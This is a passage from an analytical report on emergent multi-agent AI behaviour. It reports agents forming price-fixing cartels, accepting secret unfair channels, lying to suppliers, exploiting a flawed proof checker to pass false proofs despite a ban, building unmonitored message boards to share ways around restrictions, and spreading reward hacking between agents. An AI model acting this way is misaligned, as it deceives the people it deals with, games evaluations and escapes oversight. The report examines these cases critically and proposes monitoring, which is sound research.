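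The agents could avoid this because they played repeatedly. Suppose n sellers hold a high price and share a profit of 1 per round, so that each gets 1/n. A seller that undercuts the others takes almost the whole profit once, after which everybody sells at cost and earns nothing. If the chance of another round is always d, a seller that holds the price can expect (1/n) / (1 − d) in total. That is at least as good as undercutting if

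1 / (1 − d) ≥ n

The left-hand side is the expected number of rounds. Three sellers can therefore sustain a cartel if they expect to play at least three rounds, and eight sellers if they expect at least eight. The two sellers whose outputs settled at 4 units each were choosing only their best immediate responses, so future rounds did not affect their decisions.

When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Even after Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

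Anthropic also calls the second result collusion, but equal prices are weak evidence for it. Sellers competing as hard as possible end up charging the same price too, just above cost, and copies of one model with identical costs might choose the same price without watching each other. The gap between price and cost is a better measure, but Anthropic doesn't report it or the number of runs. The explicit agreements in the private channel are more convincing because the agents wrote down what they were doing.

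Agents that compete for money have a reason to form this cartel, but relative reward would remove that incentive. If each seller's reward were its profit minus the average of the others', they would all get zero if they all held the price, while a seller that undercut the rest would get nearly 1, so agents that compete for rank have a reason to break the agreement.

### Agents that accept an unfair advantage

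The agents in the pricing game had no choice about having a private channel. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) studied whether agents would choose to have one, using two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players place cards face down and make claims about them, which the next player may challenge. In Cleanup, players gather apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and they can freeze a neighbour for five steps.

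The researchers offered a player either a secret channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the two of them. In the standard offer, they told the player that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. A player that accepted had to name a partner, who also had to agree for the tool to work. Neither lost anything by refusing.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Changing the description changed many of the answers. The figures below are for the secret channel.

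| Model | Offer calls the channel unfair | Neutral description | Offer raises ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The two models that refused the unfair offer accepted the same channel when it was described neutrally, even though the description still said it was private and exclusive. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted it under that description. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals are hard to interpret as fairness, because it also refused tools that would have been available to every player on equal terms, whereas Qwen2.5-72B accepted those tools every time.

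Zeng and Rudzicz also removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, but kept the rules, the scoring and the offer of secret hints. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 100% to 24%. The eight open-weight models accepted as often as before. Explicit pressure to win therefore accounts for most of some models' willingness to take an unfair advantage, but other models take it without that pressure.

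Accepting an offer did not always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the hints, but Claude refused, and only 3% of the offers led to a working tool. Counting only successful alliances would miss GPT-4.1's willingness to join one.

The researchers then let four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, play with the tools. In Liar's Bar, players that shared a channel challenged 30.7% of the time on average, compared with 97.6% without one, and their points per game rose from 10.3 to 31.8. They bluffed only slightly more often and gained mainly because their partners stopped challenging them. About 74% of their messages contained a promise not to challenge.

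In Cleanup, the players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing others. Their scores levelled off while the allied pair kept earning. With the channel, equality fell from 0.94 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means everyone earns the same.

The channel changed only what two players could read, not the rules, the rewards or what the other players saw, so it is a good test of what private communication adds. The hints are a poorer test because in Liar's Bar they included advice that the pair not challenge each other, and following that advice isn't a new aim. Even the channel came with an invitation to form a secret alliance, so the agents did not have to think of one. Each game was run with only three random seeds, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

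### A year of competing vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena is the longest of these tests and the hardest to interpret. It comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in simulated businesses. In the single-player version, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. The online digest *Andon Labs*, which covers what Anthropic has published about the company's tests, reports that the instructions for the Mythos Preview run included a threat to shut down agents that underperformed. That threat made reward depend partly on how the agents ranked against each other.

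Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that included all three of its rivals. By the reasoning above, a cartel that includes everyone should appeal to an agent that wants money but do little for one that wants to finish first. The agents may have cared more about their balances than their ranking, or some may have intended to cheat later, and the instructions alone are not enough to tell which.

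Training is another possible explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states that its predecessor, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, and did not use it for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did not repeat the behaviour in Vending-Bench 2, but it was easier to swindle and negotiated worse deals.

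Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 no longer showed deception or attempts to gain power over others, but that it still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In one case it raised its prices for popular drinks by about 34% after reaching an agreement, and it often threatened a price war if its partners undercut the agreed price. Anderson's claim that the lying, cartels and threats seen in the Arena disappeared once Anthropic removed the training is therefore not quite right. Anthropic's statement concerned the single-player version, which has no rival sellers to fix prices with, so both its statement and Andon Labs' report can be correct.

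The change in training also reduced earnings less than the headline results suggest. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 ended Vending-Bench 2 with $2,992, 73% less than Opus 4.7. At the next setting down, it ended with $5,787, or 27% less. Andon Labs suspects that the model did so poorly at the highest setting because it wrote so much reasoning that it kept running out of working memory, a problem unrelated to honesty.

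The comparison between the two models is suggestive but not controlled, because Opus 4.8 also differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways. A proper test would train one model twice, with and without the training against hostile agents, and put both versions in the Arena. Results from a later model also make the pattern less clear. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it lied to a supplier about a competing offer. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

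Opus 4.8's written reasoning suggests that expected penalties influenced its choices. It went ahead with one price agreement after noting that the rules did not seem to forbid it, and rejected another as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs found that it seemed to avoid unethical actions out of fear of consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. On the environment view, clearer penalties should reduce collusion by such a model. But the model often knew that it was in a simulation, and it may have guessed at penalties that a real market would not have.

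Press reports about Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 confused the solo and competitive versions of the test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive simulation and says Opus 5 broke agreements with rival agents. The record actually came from five runs in which the model played alone, as TechFeed reports. In the Arena round of 24 July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. One round is far too little evidence to tell whether Opus 5 gained or lost by breaking agreements.

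### Scarcity and reach

Resources affect what groups do in two ways in these cases. When resources are scarce, one agent's gain leaves less for the others, which gives agents a reason to fight or to take as much as they can. Resources also determine what agents are able to do. Permissions, shared storage and channels, and enough time to keep working let a group act on an aim once it has one.

In the job queue, the agents competed for scarce slots and could do little except send requests. They got in each other's way but did nothing more ambitious. OpenAI's agents in July 2026, by contrast, could each succeed without taking anything from the others, and shared storage and budgets that lasted for days let them build on each other's work. In the codebase experiment, the agents both competed for a prize that only one could win and had enough control over the server to lock each other out.

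This pattern is plausible, but it comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. Few of them changed one factor and kept the rest fixed.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Secret channel in Liar's Bar and Cleanup | Whether two players could write to each other in private | An effect of reach |
| GovSim | Whether agents could talk | An effect of reach |
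| Pricing game | Whether sellers had a direct channel | An effect of reach, though Anthropic gives no sizes |
| Offers without the instruction to maximise | How strongly the instructions stressed winning | An effect of competitive pressure on accepting a tool |
| Codebase conflict | The model | A difference between models; scarcity and reach only as possible causes |
| Job queue | Nothing, as far as Anthropic reports | A possible effect of scarcity |
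| Vending-Bench Arena | The models, and with them the rivals each one faced | Possible effects of rivalry, instructions and training |

All three tests of reach varied communication, and none varied permissions or budgets. No experiment varied the amount of the scarce resource while keeping everything else the same, so the claim that scarcity causes conflict between AI agents rests mainly on theory and on single experimental conditions with no comparison, even though it is the more familiar of the two ideas.

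The two factors may also multiply each other's effects, so testing them one at a time is risky. Suppose 60% of groups contain an agent that tries to lock out the others under scarcity, and 5% do without it. Suppose also that 90% of attempts succeed when agents have administrator rights, and 10% succeed when they don't.

| | Administrator rights | Ordinary rights |
|---|---|---|
| Only one version can run | 54% of groups end in a lockout | 6% |
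| Each agent can run its own version | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Scarcity adds only 5.5 percentage points when agents have ordinary rights, but 49.5 when they have administrator rights. A researcher who tested only agents with ordinary rights might conclude that scarcity hardly matters. Researchers should therefore count attempted lockouts as well as successful ones. If removing administrator rights reduces successful lockouts but not attempts, the restriction has limited the damage without changing what the agents are trying to do.

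Anthropic's codebase experiment would be easy to adapt to test scarcity and reach separately. Giving each agent a server for its own version would remove the scarcity, and withholding control over other accounts would reduce each agent's reach. Running all four combinations at the present 120 episodes each would take 480 episodes per model, enough to detect differences of about 18 percentage points between any two combinations.

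## How well the behaviour survives changes of model, membership and rules

Repeating a run can show whether a behaviour was an accident, but a behaviour that appears every time may still depend on a single line of the agents' instructions. To judge how robust it is, we can also test whether it recurs with other models, persists in groups that mix models, and comes back after someone removes agents, erases their messages or changes the rules.

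The same behaviour can appear in every run with one prompt and in none with another. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a chain of five agents that chooses a treatment for a patient. The second agent finds the plan that clinical guidelines support. The third plays a biased senior clinician and recommends a worse one. The fourth checks for errors, and the fifth decides. When the instructions didn't mention the clinician's standing, the final plan was right in all ten runs. When the prompts for the last two agents described the clinician as highly experienced, but included a warning that authorities can be wrong, the final plan was wrong in all ten.

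### Repeating the run

The treatment chain is one of 15 scenarios that Huang and colleagues tested for group failures familiar from human organisations. The results below come from five of those scenarios.

| Behaviour | What the researchers changed | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers keep prices high or raise them | Basic instructions; advice to think long term; that advice plus a patient persona | 1 of 5; 0 of 5; 3 of 5 |
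| Later agents adopt the clinician's wrong plan | Whether the instructions call the clinician experienced | 0 of 10; 10 of 10 |
| A warehouse packer takes over the picker's job | GPT-4o-mini; Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 10; 9 of 10 |
| Nobody asks about an ambiguous request | Model alone; model in a team | 0%; 100% |
| Two agents pass a secret number past a monitor | Nothing | 0 of 10 |

The clinician and warehouse results are too consistent to be chance, but the pricing results could be, because a gap as large as 0 of 5 against 3 of 5 would occur about one time in six even if the persona had no effect. Huang and colleagues infer that collusion may become much more likely as agents grow more capable and more humanlike, but they varied only the prompt, and the version that only encouraged long-term thinking produced no collusion. They also say the collusion arose without explicit coordination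 channels, although every seller could message the others in each round.

The secret-number result is similarly weak evidence of safety. All ten attempts failed, but the true success rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The only model tested, GPT-4o-mini, is also old and small.

The fourth row comes closest to a comparison with an isolated baseline. Given a vague travel or trading request, GPT-4o asked for clarification when it worked alone but never did so as the first agent in a team. But the team version also gave it a role, such as planner, and a format for its output. Those instructions might have stopped it from asking even with no other agent waiting for the result. A fairer baseline would give a lone agent the same role and format.

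In another scenario, one drone agent could see a map and had to tell a second agent what each location was worth. It gave false values in all eight runs, and 72 of its 128 reports were wrong. Huang and colleagues interpret this as calibrated deception for personal gain. It may be, but they ran no version in which the agent had nothing to gain from lying, so they can't tell how many of the 72 were ordinary mistakes.

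### Why ten runs may count as one

A repeated result is less informative for AI agents than for people, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. One example is the 18 of 30 agents that picked the same branch name. Anthropic also reports that in a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half the agents chose either a program that simulates light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

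Suppose a behaviour always appears with 30% of the possible wordings of the instructions and never with the rest. Ten runs with one wording will produce it ten times or not at all. One run with each of ten wordings will produce it about three times, which is a much better guide to how often it will appear when thousands of companies write their own instructions.

Vallinder and Hughes found more variety in their 2024 experiments on cooperation. Groups of the same model could cooperate to different degrees when only the random seed changed, probably because early moves influenced everything that followed. Both results can be true if agents are predictable in their first choice but unpredictable after a hundred exchanges. In that case, a long experiment needs more repetitions than a short one.

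It is also easy to overstate how well a group of copies survives a change of members, because replacing one agent with another copy that has read the same messages hardly changes the group. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude.

### Other models

Many group behaviours do not survive a change of model. In the warehouse scenario, a picker brings items and a packer ships them. Each completed job earns 10 points, and waiting loses a tenth of a point per second. The packer works faster, so it often has nothing to do. As the packer, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually started picking, while GPT-4o-mini stood idle as its score fell to −18.8. Huang and colleagues suggest that more capable models reconsider their roles, but these two models come from different companies and differ in other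 ways, so the comparison can't show that capability is the cause. The two agents also could not communicate, so a developer could find this tendency by testing a packer alone with a scripted picker.

Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* makes a much longer comparison, using a simulated town where ten agents live for 15 days. The agents have jobs such as scientist, engineer and mediator. They must keep earning energy to survive, and they can change the town's laws if 70% approve. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception. The company ran five versions of the town with the same roles and starting conditions. Four used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture.

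| Town | Recorded crimes | Fate of the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All alive on day 16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All dead within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All dead after about 4 days |
| Mixed | 352 | 7 died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes still rising at the end |

The crime totals are hard to compare directly because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. Grok's town had far fewer crimes than Gemini's, but both averaged about 46 a day. GPT-5-mini's town was peaceful partly because its agents did too little even to stay alive. Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of them were in favour, which Emergence AI regards as rubber-stamping.

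Emergence AI says it ran each town "several times" and that the overall pattern held, but it does not say how many times, and the figures come from one run. A difference as large as 0 against 683 is unlikely to be due to chance. It is much less certain that the mixed town would reliably have more crime than Grok's.

The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. According to Verdict, Emergence builds and coordinates AI agents for businesses, and its chief executive, Satya Nitta, argues that no safeguards inside the models will be enough. He wants a separate safety layer based on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system cannot do certain things. The experiment included no such layer, so it can't show that one would work. It does suggest a simpler remedy for some of the trouble. The agents had tools for arson and punching, with only a written rule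 against using them, and removing those tools would have prevented both acts, whatever the model.

### Mixed groups

Claude agents committed intimidation and theft in the mixed town, although the all-Claude town had no crime. Emergence AI concludes that safety is a property of the whole ecosystem rather than of the model, and that a safe agent can learn bad norms from its peers.

This is a warning for developers who test their agents only among copies of themselves. But "learning norms" is just one explanation. A Claude agent in the mixed town may have stolen because it had been robbed, or because others had hoarded energy and left it short. It might have stolen just as readily in a town where a script did the robbing and no other agent set an example. That would fit the adding-up view, since the same model would be showing how it responds to scarcity or attack. Emergence AI says it does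 not offer these results as causal claims.

A useful further experiment would put Claude agents among scripted thieves that steal on a timetable and never explain themselves. Another would return Claude agents from the mixed town to an all-Claude town with their memories intact. If they kept stealing there, contact would have changed them, but if they stopped, they were probably responding to their surroundings.

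In Emergence AI's data, crime in the mixed-model town levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. The deaths seem a simpler explanation than Emergence AI's suggestion that mixing models may have limited the escalation. The mixed town's crime total was also well above 217, the average for the four single-model towns.

Influence can also run in the other direction. In Curvo and colleagues' experiments, strong models led weaker ones to fish more sustainably. So a mixed group does not reliably end up behaving like its best or worst members. Researchers would learn more from testing several proportions, such as one, three, five, seven and nine Claude agents out of ten, than from testing a single mixed group.

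### Changing the rules

Huang and colleagues conclude that warnings and appeals to fairness often fail to prevent bad group behaviour, and that the rules themselves have to change. One of their scenarios shows why. Five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power, and each asks for between 2 and 8 units. If the requests add up to more than 20, each agent receives

request × (20 / total requests)²

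All five do well if they ask for 4. But the rule rewards an agent that asks for more:

| Requests | Under this rule | If the server cut requests only in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| All five ask for 4 | 4 each | 4 each |
| One asks for 8, the rest for 4 | 5.6 for the greedy agent, 2.8 for the others | 6.7 and 3.3 |
| All five ask for 8 | 2 each | 4 each |

When the researchers told the agents to put the limit ahead of their own work, less capacity was wasted, but the group still asked for too much. The right-hand column shows the effect of changing the rule to a proportional cut. The greedy behaviour would survive, because agents would still have a reason to ask for 8, but if they all did so, each would get 4 and no capacity would be wasted.

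A new rule can also stop a behaviour but make the overall outcome worse. In another scenario, agents A, B and C queue for one processor, and each needs it for a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of processor time cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150 each. Every agent starts with $180 and earns $500 for finishing its first stage. An agent that finishes a stage may promote one other agent to the front of the queue. When promotions were free, A and C tended to promote each other and used up all the cheap hours, and B never finished its job. When each promotion cost $80, the alliance was brief, and only A completed both stages.

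Huang and colleagues count the fee as an improvement because it led to fewer monopolies, but at the prices they set, at least one agent had to lose. If the agents had taken turns, their three first stages would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and none could have paid the $600 for an expensive second stage. The alliance let two agents finish a job that none would have finished otherwise. An overseer who breaks up a coalition should therefore check what it was achieving as well as whom it excluded.

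Intervention can also break deadlock. Groups of three agents with conflicting cultural requirements had to plan a festival together. Without help, two out of three groups never came close to agreement in ten rounds. When the agent that summarised the discussion also proposed compromises, all three groups reached a stable agreement. That same agent judged what counted as agreement, so the size of the improvement is doubtful.

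Instructions, as well as rules, can change how agents behave. One remark about a clinician's experience changed the result from no errors to ten out of ten. Instructions seem to be weak mainly when following them puts an agent at a disadvantage and nobody enforces them. Google DeepMind's mathematics agents were told in their prompt that attempts to bypass the checker would be detected and earn no credit. According to Import AI, some of them then saw false proofs pass the checker and decided that the threat was a bluff. Five agents that had at first held back began to cheat, because each problem left the pool once the checker had accepted a proof, even a false one, and honest work was no longer rewarded. Removing false proofs from the shared library would have tested whether the cheating depended on that incentive, but the 24 agents that objected had no way to remove them.

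### How a minority can overturn a convention

Objectors are more likely to change a group's behaviour when that behaviour is a convention. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents from a larger population and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. A single name took over, even though no agent could see the whole population. The population could also develop a preference for a particular name when the agents showed none individually. If the researchers added a large enough minority of agents that always used a different name, the rest could switch to it. The size of the minority needed depended on the model.

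A simple model shows how a habit of the individual agents can determine that size. Suppose a share p of the agents always uses the new name. Each of the others uses whichever name it met most often in its last three encounters. If x is the share of encounters in which the new name comes up, the population settles where

x = p + (1 − p)(3x² − 2x³)

The last bracket is the chance of meeting the new name at least twice in three encounters. If p is below one ninth, or about 11%, the new name stays below a quarter of encounters. Above that, it takes over. If agents go by their last five encounters, the committed minority has to exceed about 17%, and if they have very long memories, it must approach half. If they copy only the last agent they met, any committed minority eventually wins.

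A convention can thus look stable for months and still be overturned by a modest number of stubborn agents. Controlling a fifth of the agents may be enough, which helps an operator who wants to replace a harmful convention but also helps an attacker. A developer that gives its agents longer memories would make their conventions harder for either to overturn.

The model applies only where agents benefit from doing what others do. In the mathematics swarm, agents benefited from cheating whether or not others cheated, so the 24 that objected could not change the behaviour of the 14 that cheated just by setting an example.

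Harmful ideas can also spread through messages without becoming conventions. Anderson cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) that found the risks of such spread are currently easy to mitigate. He adds that this may be partly because the ideas that would arise and spread in a real swarm are hard to simulate. If one idea in 10,000 is highly contagious, a researcher who tests 100 ideas has about a 1% chance of including one, while a large swarm may eventually produce one. Anderson also cites Weckbecker and colleagues (2026), who studied transmission through subliminal associations, which no message states openly. He expects this route to be much harder to monitor because a filter that looks for dangerous instructions would find little.

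### The same habit in other places

Agents improvised a message board on an obscure German wiki as well as on OpenAI's package service. Import AI reports that researchers found about 18,000 posts on the wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a web research task in mid-June 2026 and were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to leave messages anyway, then asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

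This happened between the first notes on OpenAI's package service in May and the attack on Hugging Face in July. The habit appeared with a different task and on a site that OpenAI didn't own. Whether the model was also different is less clear, because Import AI doesn't identify the one on the wiki. The models may have had the same training, so these cases should not count as independent confirmations.

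The UK AI Security Institute's tests are more useful here because the agents were copies of another company's model, Mythos 5. Agents in these tests coordinated through public code repositories, and the tests also included an attempt to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. Improvised coordination can therefore occur with more than one developer's models, but how often is unknown because nobody has reported the number of similar runs in which agents did not coordinate.

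A person may also be behind an agent's public behaviour. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents appeared to found religions and declare hostility to humanity, but their owners could tell them what to post. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used timing to distinguish agents' own posts from those directed by people. An agent that wakes on a fixed schedule posts at regular intervals, and a person who steps in disrupts the rhythm. Li concluded that people had driven most of the episodes that went viral. Timing can't settle every case, since an owner can write an agent's instructions in advance and leave it to post on schedule, but it is a sensible check before calling such behaviour emergent.

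### What an intervention has to reach

Whether a behaviour returns after it stops depends on what sustained it. Activity on the German wiki collapsed a day after OpenAI learned of it, probably because OpenAI stepped in. That ended the message board there, but in July agents built a new one on OpenAI's package service, where the company had just erased an earlier one.

| What carries the behaviour | What it can survive | What should end it | Possible example |
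|---|---|---|---|
| A habit from training | Erased messages, new copies | Retraining or another model | The board that returned in July |
| Files, accounts or messages left behind | The end of every agent that made them | Finding and removing them | Accounts that some Mythos 5 copies made and others used |
| Agents' expectations of one another | The loss of a few members | A large enough committed minority, or a fresh start | A shared name in the naming game |
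| A reward or opportunity in the setting | Most changes of agents | Changing the rule or closing the opportunity | Excessive requests to a shared server |

These carriers can support one another. OpenAI's agents of 19 July may have had both the earlier agents' habits and the material those agents left behind. Removing that material would have slowed the later agents down, but perhaps not for long.

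All eleven main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face stopped running on 12 July, which provided one unplanned test of what happens when a group loses members. The message board continued, and on 13 July its remaining users were still inventing new practices, such as signing their messages, so the board did not depend on the coordinators. The attack may have depended on them more, but this is hard to judge because Hugging Face's own defences soon affected it too.

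A planned version would be easy to run in a closed test. Researchers could let many copies of a group work on a harmless task until the agents had divided it up, then replace half the members of each. They would choose the half at random in some groups and remove the agents that had sent the most assignments in others. They could also vary whether the replacements could read the old messages. The group's organisation would be in its records if new agents recovered quickly with the messages but had to start again without them, and in the model if they recovered equally fast either way.

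## How fast new group behaviour appears and spreads

The speed of a new group behaviour is best measured as three times: how long until the first agent does it, until most of the group does it, and until someone who can stop it responds. A large group shortens the first time because more agents are searching at once. The second depends on how easily agents learn from one another, and the third on who is watching and what they can do.

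These times can differ widely within one case. After an agent left the first note on OpenAI's package service in May, others added notes within a day, but nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI erased them.

### The mathematics swarm

The example with the best timing data is the Google DeepMind case study of a mathematics swarm, which Davide Paglieri and five colleagues posted on 3 September 2026. They gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 conjectures to prove in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The problems ranged from easy exercises to open questions. According to tbreak, the agents had the same core instructions and differed only in their mathematical personas. They could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library. The system automatically added every proof the checker accepted to the library. The agents'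 instructions forbade cheating.

The run began at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then an agent that was stuck on a harder problem found a flaw in the checker, a lightweight program that did not fully test whether a proof established the intended statement (Kumari, 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*). Within 27 minutes, agents had submitted false proofs of all 34 remaining problems, and the checker had accepted them. The Next Web reports that the agent that found the flaw also saved the method in its memory for future runs.

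The method for getting false proofs to pass spread mostly through the library. Agents that went there to learn good technique found false proofs, worked out how they had passed, and copied the method into their own notes. Agents spread it further through private messages.

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the flaw despite the ban |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then cheated |
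| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on honest proofs |

Only 14% of the agents ever cheated, but the cheating spread to every problem in under half an hour. An overseer watching five randomly chosen agents would have had a 46% chance of seeing no cheating. Researchers should therefore measure how much of a group's output a behaviour affects, as well as how many members take part.

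Other agents reacted quickly. One audited the library, told three peers they had been "swindled", filed complaints and stopped work in protest. Another reproduced the flaw privately, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. A third suspected the exercise was a test of the agents' honesty and asked the organisers to reopen the problems. Several agents proposed repairs to the checker, and according to Import AI these included two that had cheated. But nobody read the complaints until after the run, so nobody who could have stopped it responded.

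The first cheat appeared after a hundred agents had worked for 57 minutes, a total of 95 agent-hours. If every agent has the same constant chance of finding the flaw, one agent alone would need about 95 hours on average, and an eight-hour test of a single agent would reveal the problem only about 8% of the time. This estimate rests on one discovery, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is wide, from about 26 hours to five months. The chance was also probably not constant, because the agent found the flaw only after it got stuck. Even so, a swarm can find in an hour a flaw that a short solo test would miss, because its agent-hours add up quickly.

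### What the researchers propose

Paglieri and colleagues argue that a better checker would not be enough, because every repair would start a new search for flaws. They draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as pastures and fisheries. They treat the library as such a resource and argue that its users need ways to make rules, settle disputes and impose penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences.

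They also want companies to give agents official channels that people can monitor. They argue that taking such channels away "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels" (quoted in The Indian Express, *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*). In the experiment, honest agents discovered the cheating through the same library that had spread it.

OpenAI's experience supports the warning about back-channels, but the case study did not test any of the remedies. Measuring how much the library sped things up would require running the same swarm without it, or with a library that admits a proof only after a stricter check. Letting agents punish each other could backfire, since a majority of cheats could use the same powers against honest agents. Objectors outnumbered cheats in this swarm, but hardly any agent objected to the attack on Hugging Face.

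The timings come from one run, with one model and a weak checker. The Next Web and tbreak both report that the same split between agents that cheated and agents that objected appeared in independent runs, but they give times for only one of them. The split therefore looks more dependable than the 27-minute timing.

### How a habit multiplies

A simple equation shows why spread can outpace a human check. Let N be the number of agents in a group and I the number that have adopted a new behaviour. If each adopter passes it on to others at a steady rate b, then

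dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

The left side is the number of new adopters per minute. The term bI makes growth speed up as adopters multiply, and the bracket, which is the share of agents that have not yet adopted the behaviour, slows it down as they run out. The result is an S-shaped curve called logistic growth. Starting from one agent,

I = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−bt))

In a group of 100 where the number of adopters at first doubles every 5 minutes, b is about 0.139 per minute.

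| Minutes since the first agent | Agents that have adopted the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 14 |
| 30 | 39 |
| 33 | 50 |
| 40 | 72 |
| 60 | 98 |

By the time a one-hour safety check finished, all but two agents would be affected. An overseer would have about 17 minutes to act before ten agents were affected.

Making the group larger slows the spread only a little. The time until half the group has adopted the behaviour is the early doubling time multiplied by log₂(N − 1), where N is the number of agents. With a doubling time of five minutes, that is about 50 minutes for 1,000 agents and 66 for 10,000. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 doubles the wait, and so does halving the rate at which agents pass the behaviour on.

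The equation assumes that any agent can influence any other, that all are equally willing, and that none stops. A shared library nearly meets the first assumption. The mathematics swarm did not meet the second, because 24 agents refused. The supply of problems also ran out before the cheating could spread further. An increase from 1 to 14 cheats in 27 minutes would mean a doubling time of just under 7 minutes, but the press accounts don't include minute-by-minute counts, so they don't show whether growth followed the curve.

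The third assumption matters most to an overseer. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, analyse when cheating amplifies, persists or decays as coding agents interact. The standard model of epidemics gives the simplest condition of this kind. If agents abandon the behaviour, or an operator removes them, at rate g, the equation becomes

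dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − gI

The behaviour spreads only if b is greater than g, and it then settles at N(1 − g/b) agents. In the example above, if each adopter lasts 10 minutes on average, the behaviour levels off at about 28 agents. If each lasts only 5 minutes, it dies out. An operator can therefore end the spread without catching every case if it removes adopters faster than they win over others.

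Hu and colleagues also found that agents built on small open-weight models could lead stronger commercial ones to cheat, so the first agent to adopt a behaviour does not have to be among the group's most capable.

### Reading a growth curve from July

On OpenAI's message board in July, the number of agents that had posted rose from 1 to 53 in three hours, doubling about every 31 minutes. By the sixth hour it had reached 76, far below the roughly 2,800 that continued doubling at that pace would have produced. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 76 agents and an early doubling time of 24 minutes would fit both the three-hour and six-hour counts. This is weak evidence that growth was logistic, since almost any curve with two adjustable numbers will pass through two points.

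The curve is harder to interpret because OpenAI launched its agents in batches. If 200 agents started at noon, and each took about six hours, give or take one, to conclude that its task was impossible and start looking around, arrivals at the board would begin slowly, peak at around six o'clock and tail off by eight. The running total of arrivals would also form an S-shaped curve, even though no agent had recruited another. On the real board, the later rises followed new launches.

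Measuring how long each agent took to join after its own launch would help separate the two explanations. Agents that OpenAI launched when the board was already busy should have joined faster than the first batch if the board drew them in, but after roughly the same delay if agents joined because they got stuck. The comparison would work best among agents with similar tasks and budgets, because agents get stuck sooner on harder tasks.

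### Measuring how cheating passes between agents

Experiments avoid this difficulty because a researcher can decide what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 such experiments. Reward hacking is a form of specification gaming in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass that test, and to give up and explain why if they could not complete the task.

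Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could read a record of their teammates' work, 94% cheated if the record included a cheat labelled as accepted, and 4% cheated if it contained only honest work.

A third of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record but not the sentence.

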